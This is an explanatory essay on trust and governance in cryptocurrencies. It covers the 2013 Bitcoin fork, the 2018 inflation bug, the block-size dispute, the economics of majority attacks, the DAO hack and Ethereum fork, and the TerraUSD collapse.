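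Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reconstructs the response from the developers' chat log. A miner and a Dutch exchange operator reported odd behaviour, and about an hour after the split began, the developers understood what had happened. Their first advice, to upgrade to version 0.8, was wrong. Wuille (2013) gave it in *Warning*, an email to the developers' mailing list, and forty-three minutes later asked miners to go back to version 0.7.

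The developers chose the old chain because version 0.8 could accept either chain, whereas many computers running older versions could accept only one. If most of the computing power moved to the old chain, that chain would eventually become the longer one and every computer would switch to it. If miners stayed with version 0.8, anyone who had not upgraded would be stuck on the other chain. Andresen objected at first that, under the protocol, the chain with the most computing power should win, and most of it was on version 0.8. The others persuaded him, and the operator of BTC Guild, a mining pool with between 20% and 30% of Bitcoin's computing power, offered to move the pool to the old chain, which would be enough to give that chain the majority. The developers agreed about forty minutes after recognising the split. They then used a special key to send a warning to every copy of the software.

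The split lasted nearly eight hours, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50*. Miners lost the 600 new bitcoins in the 24 blocks on the abandoned chain. BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, knew they would lose their share when they switched. A customer of the payment company OKPay also spent the same coins, worth about $10,000, twice and then publicly explained how it had worked. The price of bitcoin fell by a quarter and recovered almost immediately.

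Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, thought that Bitcoin would have carried on even if the developers had done nothing, with some inconvenience for people running old software. Princeton CITP disagrees, arguing that the split would have lasted for days, that thieves would have had time to exploit it, and that two rival currencies might have emerged. Neither view can be tested, but the second seems more plausible because many miners leave their machines unattended. In either case, the miners were trusting the developers by the strict definition, since they abandoned the chain with the most work on the advice of a few people who had advised the opposite less than an hour before.

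### The bug that developers kept quiet in 2018

Ana's payment to Ben listed an earlier payment of 0.015 bitcoin that she wanted to spend. Suppose she had listed it twice to pay out 0.03. The software had checked for this since 2012. Version 0.14, released in March 2017, skipped the check when a new block arrived, because a later step seemed to make it redundant. That step caught the problem only by crashing the program. A rewrite for version 0.15 then weakened the later step, and computers running it would usually have accepted the payment. A miner who put such a payment in a block could have created bitcoins from nothing.

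A developer known as Awemany reported the crash on 17 September 2018. Less than three hours later, Matt Corallo realised that the fault also allowed inflation, according to *Full disclosure* (2018) by Bitcoin Core, the group that maintains Bitcoin's main software. The group published a repair seven hours after the report and, the next day, a version that ordinary users could install. But it told the public only about the crash, so that people would upgrade before an attacker learned of the more serious problem. One developer published a digest of a test that demonstrated the inflation bug. The digest did not reveal the bug but would later prove that they had known about it.

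The bug's full details stayed secret for three days. Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144* reports that several developers worked them out by studying the repair, and that Bitcoin Core released the full account after somebody described the bug on a public forum. By then more than half of the computing power was running repaired software. Nobody exploited the bug on the main network, so no bitcoin owner lost money. Someone did exploit it on the developers' test network, where some computers stayed on the wrong chain until their owners fixed them by hand.

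Open code helped because outsiders could discover what the repair was for, but the fault had been public for eighteen months before anyone reported it. Users who upgraded in the first days installed the change on the word of people who had deliberately withheld its main purpose. Withholding it was probably the safest course, but users still had to trust that nobody who knew the secret would share it with a dishonest miner.

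### Who can change the rules

A few developers control the main version of the software, but they could not order anyone to install these repairs. Miners choose which blocks to extend, but exchanges, merchants and other users who run their own nodes can reject blocks that break their rules, and they will not accept the coins a miner earns from those blocks. Tightening a rule is easier than loosening one, because old software still accepts blocks that follow the tighter rule. Loosening a rule requires a hard fork, which splits the record unless everyone upgrades.

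The Cleveland Fed (2019), a regional branch of the US central bank, points out that whoever runs a payment system may have different goals than its users, as when a government creates money to raise revenue. Almost everyone wanted the same thing in the three emergencies, but the dispute over block size, from 2015 to 2017, tested the process when people disagreed.

Bitcoin's blocks could each hold one megabyte of data, or about 2,000 payments. That allowed roughly 105 million payments a year, while Visa handles about 165 billion. Some developers and companies wanted bigger blocks so more people could pay with bitcoin cheaply. Their opponents feared that only large companies would be able to afford the computers needed to check bigger blocks, leaving everyone else to rely on them. In *Bitcoin faces a crossroads, needs an effective decision-making process*, Miller and a co-author, who also wrote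 the 2013 reconstruction, called this the first truly contentious decision that Bitcoin's users had faced.

In August 2015 a group that included Andresen released Bitcoin XT, a version of the software that would allow bigger blocks if enough miners supported it. *The Bitcoin XT Fork*, a post on the investor's blog AVC, predicted that miners would decide the matter. Too few miners adopted XT. In May 2017 many of the largest mining pools and companies agreed to double the block size limit, but the developers of the main software and many users refused to follow, and the organisers gave up in November. By then some supporters of bigger blocks had left to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin adopted a more modest change that made room for more payments without shutting out old software.

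The prediction about miners was wrong, or at least incomplete. A coalition with most of the computing power could not change a rule that enough users wanted to keep. The developers who had ended the 2013 split in an evening could not resolve the dispute over block size either. Princeton CITP suggests that the split had a correct technical solution, on which people accepted the developers' judgement, while block size involved competing interests that Bitcoin's users trusted nobody to settle.

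This is good evidence for people who value Bitcoin for being hard to change. The limit of 21 million coins has even more support than the old block size had. But the process that can block harmful changes can also delay necessary ones, such as replacing Bitcoin's signatures.

### What it should cost to secure Bitcoin

An attacker with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power can reverse their own payments without exploiting a software fault. The attacker sends bitcoins to an exchange, waits for enough confirmations, and withdraws dollars. Meanwhile, the attacker secretly builds a longer chain in which the same bitcoins went to another address the attacker controls. Once the attacker publishes this chain, the exchange loses the bitcoins, and the attacker has both the coins and the dollars.

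Whether an attack on Bitcoin is worthwhile depends on its cost. Budish (2025) derives this cost from two conditions in *Trust at Scale*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The argument has circulated since 2018, when Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* said it revealed a potentially fundamental contradiction in Bitcoin's design.

The first condition concerns honest miners. Suppose they run *N* units of computing power, each costing *c* for the ten minutes it takes on average to produce a block. This includes electricity and the cost of owning the equipment. The miner who wins a block receives *p* in new coins and fees. A single unit wins with probability 1/*N*, so its expected profit is *p*/*N* − *c*. If that is positive, more miners join, and if it is negative, some leave. Entry therefore stops when profit is zero:

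*Nc* = *p*

The second condition is that an attack must not pay. An outsider who brings *A* times the honest computing power, where *A* is greater than 1, and uses it for the time in which honest miners produce *t* blocks, spends *A* × *t* × *Nc*. If *V* is the gain from the attack, security requires:

*AtNc* > *V*

Replacing *Nc* with *p* gives:

*p* > *V*/(*At*)

The network has to pay miners *p* every ten minutes for as long as it runs, whereas an attacker gains *V* once. If *V* becomes a thousand times larger, *p* must too.

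In the July 2024 manuscript of the article, Budish considers an attacker who spreads fraudulent payments over an hour and has to wait another hour for the last of them to clear. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power, or 59% of the new total, and lasts for about 14 blocks. A bare majority would cost more because it would take much longer to get ahead. *At* is about 20 in this case, so miners must receive at least a twentieth of what an attacker could gain for each block. To deter a theft of $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. With 2,000 payments in a block, that comes to $25,000 for each payment, regardless of its size. Deterring a theft of $40 billion would cost as much a year as the world produced in 2023.

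Miners actually received about $250,000 per block on average in the years before the manuscript. By the same calculation, that would deter only thefts of less than $5 million. The deterrent could be even weaker, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in the new chain. These rewards would cover the entire cost of the attack if the price of bitcoin didn't fall, the protocol didn't make mining harder during the attack, and the attacker were as efficient as other miners. Budish regards those assumptions as unrealistic but useful as a limiting case.

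Longer waits would reduce the payment needed to deter an attack. If the fraudulent payments and the wait together took a week, the necessary payment per block would fall from 5% of the possible gain to 0.09%. But deterring a $10 billion theft would still cost $478 billion a year, and few people would want to wait a week for a payment to clear.

Banks can protect large sums more cheaply because they do not have to outspend every possible robber at every moment. The same police force protects many banks, and the threat of prison deters people the police never meet. Budish estimates that the United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, most of it for purposes unrelated to finance. Bitcoin's design does not rely on this threat, so its computing power has to run all the time.

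### Replies to Budish

Nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin, even though, by the simple calculation, $250,000 per block deters only small thefts. This suggests that the calculation leaves out a large cost, which Budish thinks may be the attacker's equipment. Miners use chips built for Bitcoin's hash function and useless for almost anything else, so an attack that destroyed the value of bitcoin would also make the chips worthless. He estimates that enough equipment to match the honest miners would have cost about $12.5 billion, which is close to what the machines sold for. Counting this loss makes security about 2,500 times cheaper, and deterring a theft of $100 billion would cost a little over $100 billion a year.

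He answers that this protection depends on the currency collapsing, which would ruin honest owners as well. The prospect of a collapse also creates another motive for attack, because somebody could bet on a fall in the price of bitcoin and then cause one. In April 2024 there were about $9 billion of outstanding bitcoin futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and $24 billion on the main cryptocurrency exchanges. However, a saboteur would have to find people to take the other side of such a large bet and then collect the winnings from an exchange that may know the saboteur's identity. The threat of legal action might well deter an attack.

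The protocol itself could also punish the attacker. Since 2022 Ethereum has relied on people who lock up coins as a deposit, and it can confiscate the deposits of those who sign conflicting blocks. Budish and two computer scientists have shown that this can work without harming honest users, provided that messages cross the network within a known time and the attacker has less than two-thirds of the deposits. A larger attacker could block the punishment. Bitcoin cannot use this method because its protocol has no way to confiscate mining machines.

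Another reply is that Bitcoin's users could respond together by ignoring the attacker's chain, cancelling the stolen coins and changing the hash function so that the attacker's machines became useless. The repairs of 2010 and 2013 show that developers and miners can act within hours. Budish objects that this depends on a particular group of trusted people, which Bitcoin was designed to avoid. Changing the hash function would also make honest miners' machines worthless. Until miners had built new specialised equipment, attackers could use ordinary computers and sell them afterwards, so a second attack would be cheaper. He also asks whether a bank such as Goldman Sachs would be content to let Bitcoin's users decide whether it got billions of dollars back. If the facts were disputed, the response might resemble the argument over block size more than the quick repairs.

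Others have proposed that a victim could hire enough computing power to restore the original chain. Budish accepts that this threat might deter attackers in theory, but every large participant would have to be ready to mount a majority attack at a moment's notice.

Attackers have succeeded against smaller currencies. Budish lists eight attacks between 2018 and 2021 on currencies that had split from Bitcoin or Ethereum. These currencies include Ethereum Classic, which dates from a 2016 dispute over whether to reverse a theft.

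| Currency | Date | Reported theft | Most blocks replaced | Market value the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 | $1.0 billion |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 | $840 million |
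| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | Unknown | 7,000 | $760 million |
| Bitcoin SV | June 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | $2.4 billion |
| Bitcoin SV | August 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | $2.7 billion |

The simple calculation fits these attacks better than it fits an attack on Bitcoin. An attacker could use Ethereum mining machines against Ethereum Classic in 2020, or Bitcoin mining machines against Bitcoin SV. The machines would keep their value however much the attack damaged the smaller currency. Bitcoin's machines could not switch to a larger network after an attack, which is a good reason to think Bitcoin is safer.

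The attacks also did less damage to prices than assumed in the first reply. Ethereum Classic lost only about an eighth of its value from the first attack of August 2020 to just before the third, and Bitcoin SV was worth more before its second attack than before its first. Prices across the market were moving for other reasons, so these figures are only a rough guide. But even a modest fall would be expensive for someone attacking Bitcoin. On Budish's assumptions, equipment accounts for 40% of mining costs, and a permanent one-eighth fall in bitcoin's price would reduce the equipment's value by nearly a third, or almost $4 billion. A loss of that size would deter most thieves, though perhaps not a hostile government.

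This protection weakens when miners earn less. Each time the reward halves, fees or the price of bitcoin must rise to keep their income steady. If the price fell for a long time, miners could afford to run less equipment, and an attack would cost less.

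## The DAO: reversing a theft that the code allowed

Bitcoin's emergency repairs dealt with faults in its own software, and almost nobody objected to them. Ethereum faced a harder case in June 2016, when somebody exploited a mistake in a program running on it to take more than $50 million from thousands of investors. Ethereum's own protocol had worked correctly, and its developers, miners and users had to decide whether to reverse the theft.

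### A fund without managers

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund run by smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money according to rules in their code. Slock.it, a small company, designed it in about 900 lines of code. Anyone could buy tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and use them to vote on which projects the fund should pay for. People with more tokens had more votes.

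DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (2017) reports that between 10,000 and 20,000 people put almost 12 million ether into The DAO during a 28-day sale that began on 30 April. That was about 14% of all ether in existence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission valued it at about $150 million. DuPont gives $250 million, which fits the higher price of ether just before the attack.

Under the terms of the sale, the code took priority over any description of it, including Slock.it's own. An investor who had read only the website was agreeing to rules she might not know. But twelve "curators", including Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had lent the project their reputations, and many investors probably trusted them instead of reading the code. Slock.it had a conflict of interest, because the most popular proposal was for the fund to hire Slock.it to make electronic door locks.

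On 26 May three researchers called for a moratorium because the voting rules gave token holders bad incentives. In early June programmers warned of a more basic flaw in the way many Ethereum contracts made payments, as CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported three days before the attack. Stephan Tual, one of Slock.it's founders, wrote on 12 June that the flaw was not putting any of the fund's money at risk, according to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*. Slock.it had prepared an improved version, but because it did not control the fund, it could not install the new version until token holders approved the change, after a proposed two-week review.

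### How one balance paid out many times

Investors who disagreed with the majority could "split" from The DAO and move their share of the ether into a new fund, called a child DAO. When they did, the contract wrongly paid them before reducing their balances. On Ethereum, a payment to another smart contract can trigger that contract's code, so an attacker could write a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the first withdrawal had finished.

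Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker:

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the fund | Ether paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First request: the fund pays 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second request, before the first has finished | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Third request, before the second has finished | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| The attacker stops, and the fund updates the balance | 0 | 70 | 30 |

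Each time the fund checks the balance, it is still 10. If the contract had set the balance to zero before paying, the second request would have failed. The real attack worked for the same reason, but the ether went into a child DAO, and a separate payment let the attacker's program make the next request.

On 17 June the attacker took 3,689,577 ether, about 30% of the fund. Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto-currency panic* reported that the price of ether fell from $21 to $15 within hours, so the value of the stolen ether fell from $77 million to $55 million.

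The same code also gave the investors some time, because a child DAO could not release its ether until its own opening period ended. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, estimated that this would take at least another 27 days. Leading developers gathered in a private chat channel and pressed the main exchanges to stop trading ether, so that the attacker could not sell. DuPont reports that some exchanges resisted before giving in, fearing panic and damage to their reputations. Friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

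### Leaving the result, freezing the ether or moving it

If Ethereum's users had done nothing, investors would have lost almost a third of their money, and an unknown thief would have owned about 4% of all ether. Some people thought this was a fair result of a badly written contract. In *DAO Wars*, a post on the Ethereum developers' blog, Szilágyi (2016) noted that people disagreed even about whether there was a problem to fix.

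Buterin first proposed freezing the ether by having miners reject any transaction that took it out of The DAO or its child funds. This would only tighten the rules, so it needed no hard fork, but it would not return anything to investors. Miners could vote against the freeze through the limit they set on computation in a block.

The proposed freeze had a flaw, which security researchers described in Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016). Ethereum normally charges a fee for every step of computation. Under the proposal, a miner would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen ether, and discard it without collecting the fee if it did. Anyone could therefore have slowed the whole network by sending miners long, useless computations for free. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated both the likelihood and severity of such an attack as high, and the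 developers abandoned the freeze.

The remaining option was a hard fork, which Wilcke (2016) explained in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child funds to a refund contract, where token holders could exchange every 100 tokens for one ether.

The fork left the attacker's transactions in the record and changed nobody else's payments, although people often say it rolled back the blockchain. Ethereum, like Bitcoin, normally moves funds only with a valid signature or an instruction in a contract's code. The fork went further than reversing a payment because it moved about 12 million ether with neither. It could do this because the people running the network had installed software that made the transfer.

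### The vote and the split

The developers said they could not make this decision alone. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd complained of heavy pressure on users to support a fork and called for a vote by owners of ether. A website called Carbonvote ran one, counting coins instead of people. On 15 July, about a day before the count, Wilcke announced that the result would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the main versions of Ethereum's software.

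The vote favoured the fork, but turnout was only 4.5%, according to Buterin's essay collection *Proof of Stake*. He says such low turnout makes a result look less legitimate and lets someone with a small share of the coins sway it. Investors hoping for a refund also had the most reason to vote. According to *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025), large holders, known as whales, remain a weakness of token voting in later DAOs.

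Anyone could still reject the fork by changing a setting. It took effect on 20 July, while the stolen ether was still in the child fund. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that day that about 85% of miners had followed it. By then, the refund contract had already returned about 4.5 million ether. The miners' support is stronger evidence of consent than the coin vote, but some may just have accepted the default.

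The rest kept using the old record, which still included the attacker's ether, and called it Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Classic declaration of independence accused the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, of treating the vote as unofficial until just before relying on it. It also objected that the attacker's ether was no longer interchangeable with anyone else's. Its principles include "Code is law" and forbid changes to past transactions for any reason, but allow forks that correct faults in the protocol. Under these principles, Bitcoin's developers could have fixed the 2010 overflow bug but not discarded the blocks that contained the extra coins.

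### Whether code was ever law

The phrase "code is law" comes from a 1999 book by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. He meant that software controls what people can do, much as laws do, and that the people who write it therefore hold power. Some of Ethereum's supporters instead used the phrase to mean that any result the code allows is legitimate. Someone claiming to be the attacker made this argument in a letter, saying they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the contract.

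DuPont writes that people familiar with formal law will probably find this argument galling and almost funny, because it treats intent as irrelevant and lets terms of service override common sense. But it is awkward for investors who had accepted that the code took priority. It has less force against Ethereum's other users, because they had not agreed to The DAO's terms, and nothing in those terms obliged them to keep running the same software.

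Critics of the fork compared it to the bank bailouts of 2008, because a few influential people had decided that an investment was too important to fail, even though the code was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) discuss this using the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist whose embrace of Nazism they call highly problematic. Schmitt argued that rules work only in normal conditions, and that the real sovereign is whoever decides when conditions are no longer normal. On this view, Ethereum's code governed ordinary payments, but the attack made it obvious that people controlled the code.

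In later essays, Buterin concedes much of the point, arguing that a community's most important principles should be kept "in the minds of humans" because programmers cannot write them fully into code. Code alone cannot protect even Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins. Developers could leave the limit unchanged but create 21 million units of a second currency, "bjtcoin", and let miners swap one for the other whenever somebody makes a payment. The two would soon be interchangeable. This would double the supply without breaking the written rule, and only people could recognise it as cheating.

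The main scholarly accounts agree that a small group strongly influenced what happened. DuPont analysed 73 online documents, mostly Reddit discussions, and concluded that the fork came out of a hurried private discussion among people who knew each other. Hütten's *The soft spot of hard code* argues that expertise and reputation gave people control of Ethereum in practice, and that its developers fell back on close personal ties in the crisis. Walch's *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) calls decentralised governance a myth and compares some developers to fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in others' interests. The owners of Tulip Trading later made a similar claim about Bitcoin's developers in the English courts.

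This is good evidence that users depended on particular people, but weaker evidence that those people could have imposed any decision they liked, since a private group can propose something that most people already want. Reddit is also a poor sample of Ethereum's users, as DuPont acknowledges, and people who only wanted a profit may have posted less than people with strong principles.

A later loss showed that even insiders could not count on a rescue. In November 2017 a user deleted a contract that many Ethereum wallets made by the company Parity depended on. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reports that $150 million became permanently inaccessible. One of Ethereum's co-founders led Parity, but there was no fork to recover the money. Perhaps users had become more reluctant to interfere after The DAO, or perhaps this loss affected too few of them, since it involved a much smaller share of all ether.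 An owner could not have learned from the code why one group got its money back and the other did not. Oxford Law Blogs points out that nobody had set up a workable process for making such decisions before either loss.

This matters for the distinction between trust and confidence, because people can be confident in a contract if they know what it will do, but after July 2016 they also had to guess when other people would overrule it. DuPont cites a 2015 study by Lustig and Nardi, who surveyed Bitcoin users and interviewed 22 of them. Most thought algorithms more trustworthy than existing institutions, but they already recognised that trusting the code was not enough.

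### The freedom to leave

Supporters of the fork have a good reply to the comparison with a bailout. Nobody had to accept the fork, whereas taxpayers who object to a bank rescue cannot opt out of it. Buterin argues that blockchains are distinctive because users must agree to any change in the protocol and can "fork off" if they consider it hostile. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) explained that everyone who owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned the same amount on both chains. Someone with 50 ether who hated the fork could sell the 50 coins on the new chain, keep the 50 on the old one and carry on under the old rules.

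In practice, leaving was difficult. Both chains initially accepted the same keys and transaction format, so a payment signed for one was often valid on the other. If a user sent ten of the new coins to an exchange, somebody could copy the signed message to the old chain and send ten of the user's old coins to the exchange too. Buterin advised people to separate their coins with a special contract, and to try it with a very small amount first. Ethereum Classic blamed the Foundation for leaving out protection against such copying, and said this had cost exchanges and thousands of users money.

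A bigger limitation is that users who copy the record can't make others join them. Their coins are worth little if merchants, exchanges and programmers have gone to the other chain. This problem has probably grown since 2016, because many tokens on Ethereum now represent dollars held by a company. If the blockchain split again, there would be two copies of each token but only one dollar to back them, and the company would have to choose which copy to honour.

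The freedom to leave still distinguishes a blockchain from a bank or a state. An unhappy bank customer can move to another bank, but she cannot keep the old bank's rules running for herself and anyone who agrees with her. Being able to leave in this way gives dissenters a way to protect themselves from a bad decision, but people still make that decision, so both sides of the argument can be right.

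### Two chains with the same owners

The split created an unusually neat comparison because both chains started with the same owners and almost the same balances. If most users had valued unchangeable code above all else, they should have sold the new coins and kept the old ones.

The reverse happened. At the end of July 2020, Ethereum Classic was worth about $860 million and Ethereum more than $30 billion. A year later, Leising (2021), in *Ethereum's inventor claims the network is ready for a major update*, described Ethereum as the world's most-used blockchain. It had just hard-forked again to change how it charged fees. Most of its hard forks have been upgrades like this and have taken nobody's coins.

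Ethereum Classic's small size also undermined the principle behind it, that "code is law". The network had so little computing power that the attackers of August 2020 could replace thousands of its blocks without breaking any of its rules. A merchant who relied on the code could lose a payment under those rules, whereas Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft had left ordinary payments alone.

The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that users trusted Ethereum's developers more than they valued unalterable code. The chains differed in more than their attitude to the theft. Ethereum had the Foundation's money and staff, most of the applications, the original name and the software's default setting, and investors in The DAO could collect the Foundation-backed refund only there. Even a user with no opinion about the fork had good reason to choose Ethereum. Owning Ethereum Classic does not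 show much devotion to principle either, since everyone with ether received it for free and many later buyers were speculating. DuPont suspects that little lay behind its value except vague idealism and an interest in financial returns.

People's later use of smart contracts is better evidence of their confidence in code. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had better ways to prevent mistakes. Within five years, some contracts on Ethereum held billions of dollars. Their users could hardly count on another fork, since they had seen Parity's customers lose their money after The DAO's investors got theirs back.

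## TerraUSD: the collapse of an algorithmic stablecoin

Unlike The DAO, which lost its ether because its code did something its authors had not intended, TerraUSD failed in May 2022 although its code mostly did what its designers wanted. It was an algorithmic stablecoin, a token that relied on a trading rule instead of a reserve of dollars to hold its price. Terraform Labs, a company that Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded in 2018, launched it on a blockchain called Terra, which had its own token, Luna. *Stablecoins* (2025), a survey of the field, counts the two tokens separately and puts their peak values at about $18 billion for TerraUSD and more than $40 billion for Luna. Both became almost worthless within a week.

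### A dollar's worth of Luna

A smart contract on Terra exchanged one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of Luna, or the reverse. It destroyed the tokens it received and created the ones it paid out. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of new Luna, and sell the Luna for a two-cent profit. Each such trade reduced the supply of TerraUSD, which should have pushed its price back up. If TerraUSD rose above a dollar, traders could profit by exchanging Luna for TerraUSD and selling it. Creating Luna cost nothing, as *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) points out, so the contract could never run out of it.

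However, the contract promised a dollar's worth of Luna rather than a dollar. The number of new coins depended on Luna's market price, which the contract received from exchanges every 30 seconds. Suppose there are 400 million Luna and holders redeem one billion TerraUSD all at once. The table ignores fees and assumes that investors put the same total value on Luna before and after the redemption.

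| Luna price before | Value of all Luna | New Luna created | Luna price after | What one redeemed TerraUSD fetches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 billion | 10 million | $97.56 | $0.98 |
| $10 | $4 billion | 100 million | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| $1 | $400 million | 1 billion | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| $0.01 | $4 million | 100 billion | $0.00004 | $0.004 |

If all Luna is worth *M* dollars and holders redeem *R* dollars of TerraUSD, each TerraUSD redeemed yields *M*/(*M* + *R*) of a dollar. That is close to a full dollar when *M* is much larger than *R* and close to nothing when *M* is much smaller. The damage also builds on itself, in what traders call a death spiral. In the third row, Luna's price has fallen to 29 cents, so redeeming another billion TerraUSD would create 3.5 billion more Luna. Luna owners who see this coming have a reason to sell before the redemptions start, which lowers the price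 further.

The assumption that Luna's total value is fixed matters here. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) compares TerraUSD to a bond that its owner can convert into a company's shares. Each redemption creates more Luna, but it also cancels a claim on Luna. Investors who understood this would have allowed for future redemptions when they priced Luna, so its price need not have fallen when they came. But Liu and colleagues found that many people on social media treated Luna's value as separate from the amount of TerraUSD outstanding. Even well-informed investors could not have saved the system once Luna was worth less than the claims on it.

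Luna entitled its owners to a share of Terra's fees and a vote on its rules, but most of the demand seems to have been speculative. In the seven months before the crash, exchanges, Terraform and Terra's administrative accounts made up 84% of Luna's trading volume.

### Anchor's 19.5 percent

People held TerraUSD mainly to deposit it in Anchor, a lending service on Terra that paid depositors 19.5% a year. Similar services on Ethereum paid 2% to 3% on other dollar tokens in early 2022. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD in existence.

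A lending service normally pays its depositors from the interest it charges borrowers. Anchor also gave borrowers tokens as an incentive, and Liu and colleagues calculated that these were generous enough that borrowing always cost less than depositing earned. Many users therefore borrowed from Anchor and deposited the loan back into it. These loans made up at least a fifth of the total and often as much as three-fifths.

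A reserve fund covered Anchor's shortfall. Terraform put $71 million into it in July 2021. In February 2022, the Luna Foundation Guard, an organisation Kwon had announced a month earlier to defend TerraUSD's price, added 510 million TerraUSD. Both raised the money by exchanging Luna for new TerraUSD. By April the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, nearly as much as the whole interest bill of about $6.4 million a day (19.5% a year on $12 billion).

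Owners of Anchor's token set the deposit rate by vote. They had little reason to lower it quickly, because their token earned more as deposits grew, while the growing risk fell on owners of Luna. In March 2022 they finally agreed to let the rate fall by at most 1.5 percentage points a month, starting on 1 May.

The supply of TerraUSD also did not grow through independent traders responding to its price, as the trading rule suggests. Just 26 addresses accounted for 90% of the exchange of Luna for TerraUSD. Terraform controlled 24 of them, and the other two belonged to a trading service and to the firm Jump Trading. In November 2021, voters approved Kwon's proposals to convert 88.7 million Luna from a community fund, and the supply of TerraUSD rose from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion within days.

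### From 7 to 13 May 2022

Luna reached its highest price, $119.18, on 5 April and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. Depositors left Anchor faster than before. By 7 May, all the Luna in existence was worth only about $4 billion more than all the TerraUSD.

That day, a Saturday, two large holders withdrew between 375 and 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor in several batches. At 9:44 p.m. UTC, Terraform made a planned withdrawal of 150 million TerraUSD from a trading pool on Curve, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, to set up a new pool. Four minutes later, one of the large holders withdrew its last 85 million from Anchor and sold all of it on Curve in a single trade. Other large sales followed, and TerraUSD slipped to 97.5 cents before Terraform's automated traders brought it back to about 99.5.

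Withdrawals continued on 8 May, but the price stayed close to a dollar because Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard were buying. The foundation had entered the weekend with about 80,300 bitcoins and $50 million in other stablecoins. According to an audit report it published that November, the defenders spent nearly all of these reserves, about $2.5 billion, on TerraUSD and Luna. That figure may be unreliable, because *Do Kwon Pleads Guilty To Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says that Kwon had a misleading "third party audit" distributed after the crash, though it does not name the report.

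Late on 9 May, the total value of Luna fell to that of TerraUSD. Many holders took this as a sign that Luna could no longer back every TerraUSD. Withdrawals from Anchor sped up and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. For a while on 10 May, the price seemed to have steadied below a dollar, and some small holders bought more.

The last attempt to restore the price failed on 11 May. By then redemptions were creating enormous numbers of new Luna, as in the bottom rows of the table. The supply grew from fewer than a billion on 11 May to 5.89 trillion two days later, and the price fell from about $50 earlier in the run to around a millionth of a dollar. The exchange between the two tokens stopped on 13 May. TerraUSD ended that day below 20 cents, and Anchor had less than 2 billion left.

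Over the week, users redeemed 7.42 billion TerraUSD, worth $4.65 billion at market prices. Anchor depositors redeemed at most 700 million of their 12 billion through the contract and sold most of the rest on exchanges. One reason they redeemed so little is that the contract charged higher fees as volume rose, to stop traders from manipulating the Luna price it relied on. It could handle $293 million a day at the normal fee, and during the run the fees rose almost in step with the discount on TerraUSD. Depositors who redeemed also risked Luna falling before they could sell it. Kurovskiy and Rostova (2023), in *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail*, likewise conclude that flaws in TerraUSD's design made it harder to stabilise.

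### Who ran first

Liu and colleagues used Terra's public blockchain to trace the run to individual addresses, combining 228 million transactions involving 3.7 million addresses with trading data from 19 exchanges. In their view, no single attacker caused the collapse. Anchor's reserve was shrinking, Luna's price was falling, and some depositors had already left in April. When a few large holders sold on 7 May, others saw the sales on the blockchain and followed. One of the first two sellers had 175 million TerraUSD ready to sell around noon but waited until that night, after other large traders had begun to leave, which looks more like nervousness than a planned attack.

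Others disagree. *Stablecoins* attributes the collapse to an attack involving a large sale and to the excess creation of Luna. *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024) summarises a study, based on proprietary data, which found that a small group of users started the crash by exploiting weaknesses in the system and profited from it. The blockchain can't settle the matter, because it shows who sold but not why, and omits bets placed elsewhere on a fall in the price. Still, a sound system worth tens of billions of dollars should have survived an attack of a few hundred million.

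There is clearer evidence that small holders lost a larger share of their money than large ones. The 109 individual addresses with more than 10 million TerraUSD in Anchor held about 5 billion in total. Their withdrawals began earliest and were almost complete by the end of 12 May. Withdrawals from addresses with between 1,000 and 10,000 TerraUSD began nearly two days later, and about half of that money was still in Anchor at the end of 12 May. From 6 to 13 May the largest holders lost an average of 26%, while those with less than 1,000 TerraUSD lost 76%.

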